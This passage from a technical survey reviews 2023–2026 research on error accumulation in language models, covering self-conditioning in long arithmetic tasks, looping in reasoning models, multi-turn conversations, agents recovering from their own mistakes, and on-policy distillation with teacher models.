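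In the 2025 tests, accuracy fell with both length and earlier errors, but only the effect of length shrank with model size. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose.

The scoring would give a model no credit for a turn in which it noticed an old mistake and went back to the true total, because its reply would not equal the previous reply plus the new number. This probably didn't happen often, since even the largest of these models could not reliably add more than six numbers in one reply without written reasoning.

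The second bracket measures a harm that exposure bias can produce, but it doesn't identify the cause. The model may do badly because contexts full of wrong totals are unfamiliar. Or it may continue the text as such texts usually continue, as it learned to do in pretraining. A document with many wrong sums will probably contain more of them, so even a perfect model of the pretraining data would self-condition. Sinha and colleagues lean toward this second explanation, in-context imitation. They compare self-conditioning to learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which larger models do better. That would explain why size doesn't help.

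Models do imitate earlier errors in simpler cases. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice questions into the context as the model's own earlier replies. They chose these answers at random from the three wrong options, so about a third of the model's mistakes would match them by chance. After ten such replies, seven small open models repeated the inserted answer in 75% to 99% of their mistakes. A wrong suggestion from the user had a similar effect, so the error need not look like the model's own. In the running-sum task, however, the correct total changes every turn, so there is no single answer to copy, and a model would have to imitate the unreliability of the earlier replies.

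Whether self-conditioning makes errors accumulate depends on how strong it is. Suppose a model errs with probability $a + bf$ when a share $f$ of its earlier replies is wrong. If $b$ is below 1 and $a/(1-b)$ is a valid probability, the error rate settles where $f = a + bf$, which gives

$$f = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.5$, which are also invented values, the error rate climbs from 2% toward 4%. The model makes about 3.8 errors in 100 turns and 39 in 1,000, so errors grow only slightly faster than length. Stronger self-conditioning would keep the rate climbing for much longer. In the experiments, turn accuracy continued to fall beyond 100 turns even for models that had done very well up to that point, but context length could again explain part of this later decline.

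Similar caution applies to the widening gap that Chen and colleagues reported for distilled models. They took the student's total divergence from its teacher on text the student generated and subtracted the total on gold text. This difference grows with length even if every token adds the same small amount.

### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checking

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out reasoning before each reply, showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier totals were all correct or all wrong.

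Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to reach a correct answer instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the cause may be that the context omits the reasoning from earlier turns, so there is less old output to influence the new reply.

The first explanation needs qualifying, because most of these Qwen3 models use the same parameters whether thinking is on or off, and they self-condition when it is off. Reinforcement learning can't have removed the tendency from the parameters altogether, so its benefit would have to come through the reasoning the model writes. The researchers also read some of this reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier totals. If the models recalculated the sum from the words in the context, earlier wrong totals could not affect their answers. That works well here, but it wouldn't help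 in a task where the model has to build on its earlier output.

Three other tests bear on the question:

- Deleting all but the most recent turns let Gemma3-12B continue accurately for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because only the latest total matters in this task. It also shortens the context, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding mistakes.
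- Asking models to recheck the previous total before each reply helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the longer replies soon filled its context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. They often failed at the recheck itself, sometimes by making arithmetic errors.
- Telling Gemma3 to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. The reasoning had to stay in the context, because otherwise the models stopped reasoning after a few turns.

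The Gemma3 result fits the idea that removing old reasoning is what helps, but doesn't prove it, because the Gemma3 and Qwen3 models also differ in their training. A better test would keep the earlier reasoning in the context of a Qwen3 model with thinking enabled.

Thinking also does not protect models from every kind of flawed context. Nam and colleagues tested three commercial models on geometry problems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. All three became less accurate when the context contained a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

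Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. With thinking, the totals were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. These scores are from 2025, and newer models complete much longer tasks. If every uncorrected mistake ruins the sum, 80% accuracy over 2,176 additions requires at most about one such mistake in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 was reading its own output throughout, so a long context of its own text did it little harm on this task.

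### A ledger with 400 records

In October 2026 a follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested several skills within the same long run. It gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, 400 records one after another. For each record the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

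The count stayed correct for 8,000 steps on each of two machines. So a model's own output doesn't inevitably degrade its later output, at least when each step only requires adding 1 to a number it has just written. The running sum requires a lookup and a harder addition, which may be why its accuracy declines.

Serval then changed one of the model's earlier counts to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, adding 1 correctly each time, so every later count was wrong. Kääriäinen's learner behaves the same way, and turn accuracy showed no self-conditioning. When a reminder of the true count preceded every record, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

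Context can also reduce accuracy when it contains no mistakes. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count fail in all 20 runs on both machines. The model also missed more duplicates, and reported more that did not exist, in the second half of the run. This increase remained when Serval counted only the steps up to and including the model's first error of any kind. On one machine, the rate rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but they suggest that the model performs worse as the context and the list of codes to remember grow, even when it has made no earlier errors.

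### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens in one reply, and some get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often open models do this on 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 items (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

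With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the teacher whose responses it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. Most models looped more often on harder problems. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's.

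A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning, and they describe how such errors can start a loop before the context contains any mistake. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the next step of a proof with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate the problem with probability 0.3. The student can't tell which of five possible next steps is right, so training spreads the 0.7 evenly over them:

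$$\frac{0.7}{5} = 0.14 < 0.3.$$

With greedy decoding, the teacher takes the next step and the student goes back. If nothing has changed when the student reaches the same point again, it goes back again.

This failure occurs because the student hasn't learned the hard step. It would make the same choice after the teacher's own text, a context that SFT covers, so the failure is not exposure bias. In the terms of the theory, the student fails to match its expert even on the expert's states.

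The researchers reproduced the effect with a small Transformer trained from scratch to navigate a graph in which one choice of path was very hard to learn. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in about 5% of trials, while guessing randomly among the five paths would have succeeded in 20%. When the training examples also included wrong turns and restarts, accuracy at temperature 1 was 72%, but the routes were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

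Loops also arose when no choice was hard to learn. In a second version, the training examples followed randomly chosen paths among the five and started over after each dead end. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probability, so greedy decoding repeatedly led it to the same dead ends. These differences did not come only from self-conditioning, in which the model copies earlier moves that remain in its context. The model's second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

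In-context imitation matters more once a loop has begun, because each repetition makes the next more probable. Pipis and colleagues call this a catalyst and count it as a form of error accumulation. In their graph task, adding looping examples to 0.1% of the training data was enough to produce this effect. They later corrected a programming error that had affected the graph experiments and the strength of the effect, but not the tests on existing reasoning models.

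Two experiments in which a teacher model took over a student's response help separate how loops start from how they continue. In one example, Pipis and colleagues cut off the student's response just before its final loop and let QwQ-32B continue. With greedy decoding, the teacher avoided the loop and made progress on the problem. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher took over from the student 200 tokens after the repetition had begun and continued the loop in 93% of cases, also with greedy decoding. The models differ and the first result is a single example, but together they suggest that a student's poor learning starts the loop and that the repeated text then keeps a stronger model looping too.

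The 93% figure also supports the earlier suspicion that a learner can score well on the excess-error measure by repeating itself when a model is used as the expert.

The link with distillation is less clear on other tasks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found no significant relation between looping and either model size or distillation. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of the problems, while the larger Qwen3-32B looped on 31%. Commercial models from 2025 looped less often. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each looped on 5% of the problems with thinking and 7% without.

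Part of this disagreement may come from decoding and the choice of tasks. Duan and colleagues used some randomness in the main comparison of open models, whereas the student-teacher gap was largest under greedy decoding. Looping also depends on the kind of output. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that under default sampling, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose responses but 21% of its structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of its prose responses and 16% of its structured ones.

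Developers still train models to avoid loops. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes an extra training stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. This stage finds the token where a loop begins in the model's own output and makes plausible alternatives more likely at that point.

### MD5 in 196 tool calls

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that models must fail at long, exact tasks. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, calculate MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit code called a digest. The calculation has 64 rounds and keeps four numbers of up to ten digits each. Each round needs three calls to software tools, and two calls at the start and two at the end bring the total to 196. The tools do the arithmetic. The model has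 to make the calls in order, swap the numbers' positions after each round and copy every number exactly, because one wrong digit makes the digest wrong.

On the service where the model did best, the digest was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62%. Another 71 runs produced no digest, some because they were development runs that the researchers aborted and others because the model looped or stopped early. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate was 20%. On a second service, with the same parameters, only two runs produced a digest, and both digests were wrong.

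Success depended most on whether the model's reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context. When the software removed it, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies didn't help. Pai and Xian give no success rates for these comparisons, but the finding complicates the idea that thinking models do well because their old reasoning disappears. In the running-sum task, the words and the latest total contain everything the model needs, but in MD5 the old reasoning probably helps it keep track of the round and where each number goes.

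A mismatch with training other than exposure bias may also be involved. If gpt-oss-120b learned to use tools with its earlier reasoning in a special part of the context, removing or moving that reasoning creates contexts unlike those in training, even if every number in them is correct.

In a harder version, more copies of gpt-oss-120b replaced the tools and did the arithmetic. Three copies answered each request independently and the majority answer was used, which removed most arithmetic errors. The remaining failures came mainly from the model managing the sequence, which put numbers in the wrong positions or skipped steps. Seven long runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. Because this error recurs at the same place, it looks more like a systematic error of this model than a random one that becomes more likely with length.

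The correct runs show that a model can work through a long context of its own output without losing accuracy. They can't show how it reacts to its own mistakes, because a run with an uncorrected wrong number can't end in the correct digest. The failed runs are more useful for that. Pai and Xian inserted the first error of each failed run into an otherwise correct calculation to see what digest it would produce alone. They report that each failed run had a single original error, whose effects spread through the later numbers. Self-conditioning would have produced further original errors. The experiment involved one model and few completed failures, and the tools returned exact results throughout. Mistakes also couldn't change anything outside the text, a limit that *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes in the earlier work on self-conditioning.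 When an agent deletes a file by mistake, correcting the text in its context doesn't bring the file back.

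## Effects of a model's own history in conversations and agent tasks, 2025 to 2026

In the running-sum task, the user's words were fixed in advance, so a wrong reply could only affect the text that the model read later. In a real conversation, the user reacts to what the model writes, and may correct a misunderstanding or build on it. An agent also changes things outside the text. If $s_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action, $o_t$ the reply from a tool or user, and $w_t$ the state of the files, databases and accounts that the agent works on, then

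$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = f(w_t, a_t).$$

A mistaken action therefore becomes part of the model's context and also affects the outside world. Outside feedback can reveal a mistake the model would have missed by itself, but an unnoticed mistake can do lasting damage.

### The same task at once or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. In one math problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the gradual version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. A small language model played the user and chose which fact to reveal next.

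They divided 600 instructions in this way. The tasks included writing programs and database queries, calling software functions, solving math problems and summarizing documents. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format. Every model did worse when the information came in pieces, by 39% on average. When the user sent all the pieces together as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

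Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi compared a model's better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its worse runs (the 10th percentile). When the model received the instruction in pieces instead of whole, the better runs scored 16% lower, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's gap was about 3 points with the whole instruction and about 30 points with the pieces, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. Small differences early in a conversation evidently led to very different results.

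They also tried repeating the user's information, on four of the tasks. The scores are out of 100.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

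The fourth row is the experiment's best evidence that the history itself lowers performance. The last message contains everything the model needs, as in the second row, and the model has already had several chances to answer. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it saw the list without the earlier conversation. But the history made the context longer and included the user's earlier messages as well as the model's replies, so this comparison can't show which of these lowered the score.

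Laban and Hayashi suspect that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then hold on to those assumptions. On programming and math tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first offered a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so how the problems varied may explain part of the difference in scores. The models' correct programs were also 27% longer in the piecewise format, as one would expect if the models kept patching an old draft.

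Translation was an exception, as neither of the two models tested did worse when the user revealed a German document two sentences at a time. The translation of earlier sentences stays correct when new ones arrive, but any answer to Jay's problem given before the user mentions that snowballs melt will be wrong. A model's own text therefore seems to do most harm when it contains conclusions that later information should overturn.

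### Replaying conversations without the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of the model's own replies. They ran the same kind of piecewise conversation with five models, some of them newer. The models scored lower than when they received the whole instruction at once, with drops ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replayed each finished conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final reply, which they scored with the benchmark's usual test.

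Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577, on a scale from 0 to 1. This recovered only about a seventh of the average loss from the piecewise format, which was about .19.

The shorter context did not cause the gain. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was .068 with the long replacements and .069 with the short ones.

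The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by .223 on function calls and fell by .133 on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored .149 lower on average without its earlier replies.

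To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole instruction. They replaced one reply at a time, let the model rewrite all the later ones, and kept the user's messages fixed. In 151 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score, and in 100 of those, more than one did. Most edits had no effect, and about one in ten made the result worse.

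Some of these improvements are probably luck. Li and colleagues selected conversations that went badly, tried about six edits on each, and compared the results with the original run instead of a fresh run of the unedited conversation. If a fresh run of a failed conversation succeeded one time in ten, six runs would include at least one success 47% of the time. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 48% of the failed conversations had a successful edit. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvements, because when they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

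The effect of replacing a reply was only weakly related to the reply's position in the conversation (a correlation of −0.14) and unrelated to its distance from the end. If early mistakes led to ever more mistakes, replacing an early reply should have helped much more than replacing a late one. The design holds the user's messages fixed, although a real user would probably have answered different replies differently.

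### Real users and lasting misunderstandings

Real users seldom split one instruction across several messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' later messages in recorded conversations with different amounts of history. GPT-5 judged the answers. They were often about as good with one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies, or with only the last exchange, as with the full history, partly because 36% of the later messages made sense by themselves. Removing the whole history, including the user's messages, made the answers much worse.

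In one of these conversations, a user received code that grouped data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE. With the old reply in its context, the model copied the UMAP code's distance setting into the new program, which caused a bug. The model wrote correct code when the old reply was left out. In the main tests, the earlier replies came from the recordings, not from the model being tested, so a model can also pick up errors from another model's text.

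A single misunderstanding can keep an assistant from the right answer even if it makes no further mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that understands "before 6 p.m." The assistant then rules out the right flight, so every flight it proposes will be wrong, however well it handles the rest of the conversation. When the traveler rejects a proposal, the assistant can tell that something is wrong, but not which of its earlier conclusions to give up. Starting again would discard the correct conclusions too.

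For each flight the traveler might want, the method identifies which recorded conclusions would have to be wrong if the traveler wanted that flight. A conclusion is suspect if it rules out many otherwise plausible flights. The program drops highly suspect conclusions, checks moderately suspect ones with the traveler, and keeps the rest. In tests with several kinds of free-form conversation, the method needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns after a first failure than the best alternative. It assumes that the user's answers to these checks are reliable.

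### Correcting the record but not the world

The work on self-conditioning found that earlier errors in the context make later ones more likely, which suggests that removing them could help. In the running-sum task, correcting an earlier total also gave the model the right number to continue from. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* tested removing errors from the context of agents whose mistakes persist in their environment.

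In the first experiment, the agent has to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up candidates with tools and entering the right one in each square. The researchers saved 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the saved point for up to 24 more steps. The grid was the same each time, but the record of earlier actions differed.

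In one task, the earlier agent had entered item C1795 where C4801 belonged. A truthful note, added to the end of the record as a user message, included the mistaken action, the right item and the fact that the wrong one was still in the grid. The rewritten record showed the agent entering C4801 successfully, although the grid still contained C1795. The recovery score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that were right at the end.

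| Record given to the new agent | Recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Rewritten to show the right entry | 43.7% |
| Original plus a note without useful information | 50.6% |
| Original plus the truthful note | 65.8% |

The rewritten record contains the right item and the original does not, so an agent that copied what it saw should have done better with the rewritten one. The agent did worse, probably because it uses the record to decide what is left to do. If the record shows that a square is already right, the agent has no reason to check it. That can't be the full explanation, because 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost came from other squares, for reasons the researchers don't know.

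In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving the right item had no clear effect. A note with only the right item raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original record, and the full note raised it by 16.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from supplying the right item, which software that manages an agent's history usually wouldn't have. The truthful note and the rewritten record also differed in apparent source as well as truth, since the note looked like a message from the user and the record looked like the agent's own action.

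In another set of runs, the grid was also corrected to hold the right item, so the rewritten record matched the world while the original still showed the wrong entry. On average, the agents did no better with the rewritten record than with the original. At least in this task, one visible error in a long record therefore did little harm once its consequences were gone.

The second experiment tested agents working with simulated everyday apps. Just after an agent changed a database, for example by saving a draft email, the researchers separately set whether the change was really in the database and whether the record reported success or failure, so the same record could appear with either database state. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete.

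| Record reports | Change missing from the database | Change present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did best when the record was true. After a false report of success, they sometimes never made the missing change, and after a false report of failure, they sometimes repeated a change they had already made. When the change had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with 4% after a true success report. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the failure report also stated that no data had changed. Five of six other models showed the same pattern, although the result for GPT-5 was less certain. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, showed no clear effect.

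The researchers had to create the mismatches in the second experiment because all 72 changes reported as successful in their unedited runs had taken effect. In the grid task, where a tool's confirmation meant only that it had stored the value, mismatches arose on their own. In 393 of the 1,074 runs where the agent declared itself finished, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered.

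### Repeating a call that has just failed

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, learn from a tool's error messages. Each test included a faulty tool call, made by altering a correct one. Gumaan measured the probability the model assigned to that exact call before it had been tried, and again after the context recorded the call and its error message.

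The failed call became more probable in all six models. Among four candidate calls, its share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. To find the cause, Gumaan also replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. The change in the log probability of the failed call $a$ then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{call, error})}{\pi(a \mid \text{no record})} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{call, neutral})}{\pi(a \mid \text{no record})} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{call, error})}{\pi(a \mid \text{call, neutral})}.$$

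The first part, the effect of having the call in the context at all, made up 83% of the total. The models were mostly copying text, and the error message did little to stop them.

Repeated failures strengthened the effect, but by less each time. The first failure raised the log probability of the call by about 17 on average. In tests on two of the models, a second failure of the same call added 3.3 and a third added 0.7.

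Gumaan then ran one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 short tasks with greedy decoding. The second column gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action in the same task.

| Context after a failed call | Repeated failures | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
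| A description of the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
| No trace of the attempt | 80% | 33% |

Removing all trace of the attempt caused the most repetition because it restored the context that had produced the faulty call, and greedy decoding makes the same choice in the same context. With random sampling, the model would sometimes choose differently. Less repetition did not mean more tasks solved, because this model often wrote ordinary prose where it should have called a tool.

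These models are tiny by current standards, and within each family the larger ones had a weaker tendency to repeat.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues studied how agents deal with their own mistakes when nobody edits their history. They collected 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered if the agent resolved it without outside help. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the problem one step later, and soon reopened the airline's page to continue.

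The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors on desktop tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. Recovery usually took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. In 172 cases the agent resolved the error without showing that it had recognized it.

In the 727 task records that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery may not have caused all of this difference, because easier tasks and more capable models would raise both recovery and completion. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks, 18.0%, when they recovered from only some errors. Those records must contain at least two errors each, so they probably include more of the hard tasks.

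Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix every time.

None of these studies measured how the number of errors grows with the length of a task, so they don't directly show whether errors accumulate. They do show that the answer depends on whether the agent can see and undo its mistakes. If it soon repairs them, the steps it loses grow only in proportion to the task's length, as in the earlier example where each mistake spoils five tokens. But suppose an agent errs on one step in 1,000 and recovers within two steps from nine mistakes in ten, while the tenth stays hidden and spoils every later step. It then loses an average of about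 0.7 steps in a 100-step task and 50 in a 1,000-step task, about 70 times as many. Nearly all the loss in the longer task comes from the hidden mistakes.

Real hidden mistakes usually do less damage than that. In the grid task, after the rewritten record had concealed an error, the agents still got 44% of the scored squares right. The damage also varies with the task. A wrong square in a meal plan leaves most of the others unaffected, but a misread departure time rules out the right flight until somebody corrects it.

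## Training on the model's own outputs, 2023 to 2026

DAgger needed an expert who could label any state. By 2023 a large language model could do this for half-written text, because it gives a probability to every possible next token, even after a mistake. Researchers began to train smaller models by having large ones label the text that the smaller models write, a method they now call on-policy distillation.

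### Scoring the student's tokens

The method starts from a student that can already write passable responses, usually after SFT. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. This takes one parallel pass, as in teacher forcing, because the text already exists.
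3. For each token, the training program subtracts the student's log probability from the teacher's.
4. The program makes tokens with a positive difference more probable and tokens with a negative difference less probable, then discards the response.

On average, these updates lower the reverse KL divergence, in which the average runs over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. If the teacher also writes the gold text for SFT, the two methods minimize

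$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \ \text{(SFT)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{student}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\big] \ \text{(on-policy distillation)},$$

apart from a constant in the SFT loss. Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The contexts come from a different writer, and the divergence runs in the other direction. Only the change of contexts addresses exposure bias directly.

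Suppose the student has written "The capital is" and only three tokens can follow. The last two columns give each divergence's average push on a token's raw score. For the forward KL, this is the teacher's probability minus the student's. For the reverse KL, it is the student's probability times the amount by which the token's log ratio exceeds the average, which is −0.43 here.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Log of teacher/student | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL |
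| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.89 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.47 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

If the student samples "Lyon", the program records −3.00 for that token. The teacher then scores the next token given "The capital is Lyon", a context that never appears in SFT on flawless answers.

The teacher's score measures how predictable a token is, not whether it is correct. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows a student model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but did not penalize the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from that reasoning.

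Like DAgger, the method trains the learner in states it reaches itself, with an expert judging each one. But DAgger's expert gives the right action, while the sampled reverse KL only scores the token the student chose. If the student samples "Lyon", the score can show that the teacher gives it a low probability without showing that the teacher finds "Paris" more likely. DAgger also keeps the data from all rounds, and its expert can give the right action in any state, which a teacher model may not be able to do.

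### The two papers of 2023

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) took a fraction $\lambda$ of the training responses from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset. Any divergence can be used with either source. Their main results on summaries and arithmetic used student-written text with the ordinary forward KL, which is possible because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, rather than a single token.

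The students were T5 models with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On grade-school math problems, training only on the student's own solutions worked better than training on a mix of those and the fixed solutions, or on the fixed solutions alone. On news summaries, a student trained on its own summaries of 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, did better than one trained by ordinary distillation on the whole dataset.

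These comparisons can hold the divergence fixed, so they show that the source of the text matters, but not that the student's errors accumulated less. A student that writes its own solutions also trains on new text at every step, whereas the fixed math dataset had only about 5,300 solutions, so part of the gain may come from less memorization. Schmidt's argument about regularization also applies here. A control in which the teacher wrote new solutions at every step would help separate the effect of new text from the effect of the student writing it.

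Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, chose the reverse KL for much the same reason that Huszár had given in 2015, that the forward KL makes a limited model write nonsense. They also credited each token with its consequences, by adding up the log ratios of that token and all later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_T(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}{\pi_\theta(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}.$$

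This resembles SEARN, which also penalized each choice for the errors it led to later. Thinking Machines Lab's simpler version scores each token on its own, as DAgger does, and the company found no benefit from including later tokens in the score.

Most log ratios are negative, so summing them tended to give longer responses a lower total, and students learned to write very short responses. Small students also produced repeated phrases to which the teacher gave a high probability. Gu and colleagues therefore averaged the log ratios over the remaining tokens and sampled from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. Without the averaging, a score for overlap with reference answers fell from 24.6 to 14.7, and without the mixing it fell to 20.4. A low reverse KL always means that the teacher gives the text a high probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable",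 but the text can still be repetitive.

*MiniLLM* contains the most direct evidence in this literature that training on a student's own text reduces error accumulation. Gu and colleagues measured the excess accumulated error, as defined by Arora and colleagues, for a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student, with its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher as the expert. The excess kept growing with text length under the standard methods, but with MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens, which suggests that errors no longer accumulated.

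The size of the reduction is harder to interpret. The excess is a percentage of the student's error on gold text, so a method can lower it by making the student worse on gold text. If a student's total error is 100 on gold text and 150 on its own text, the excess is 50%. If training raises the error on gold text to 130 and leaves the other at 150, the excess falls to 15%, even though the student does no better on its own text. But worse performance on gold text wouldn't easily explain why the curve levels off, so the leveling is better evidence than the low values.

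*PromptKD* (2024) also reports excess error that grows with length for most of the distillation methods it compares. *LLMR* (2024) reports high exposure bias for students trained with either forward or reverse KL divergence, which counts against Thinking Machines Lab's claim that reverse KL inherently reduces exposure bias.

### Costs in Qwen3 and at Thinking Machines Lab

Interest grew when Alibaba's Qwen team used the method for its Qwen3 models. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the team's results for a student model that was first trained on a teacher's text. The results cover AIME'24, the 2024 edition of the mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

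| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation from the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The last row leaves out the cost of producing the teacher, which somebody has to train first.

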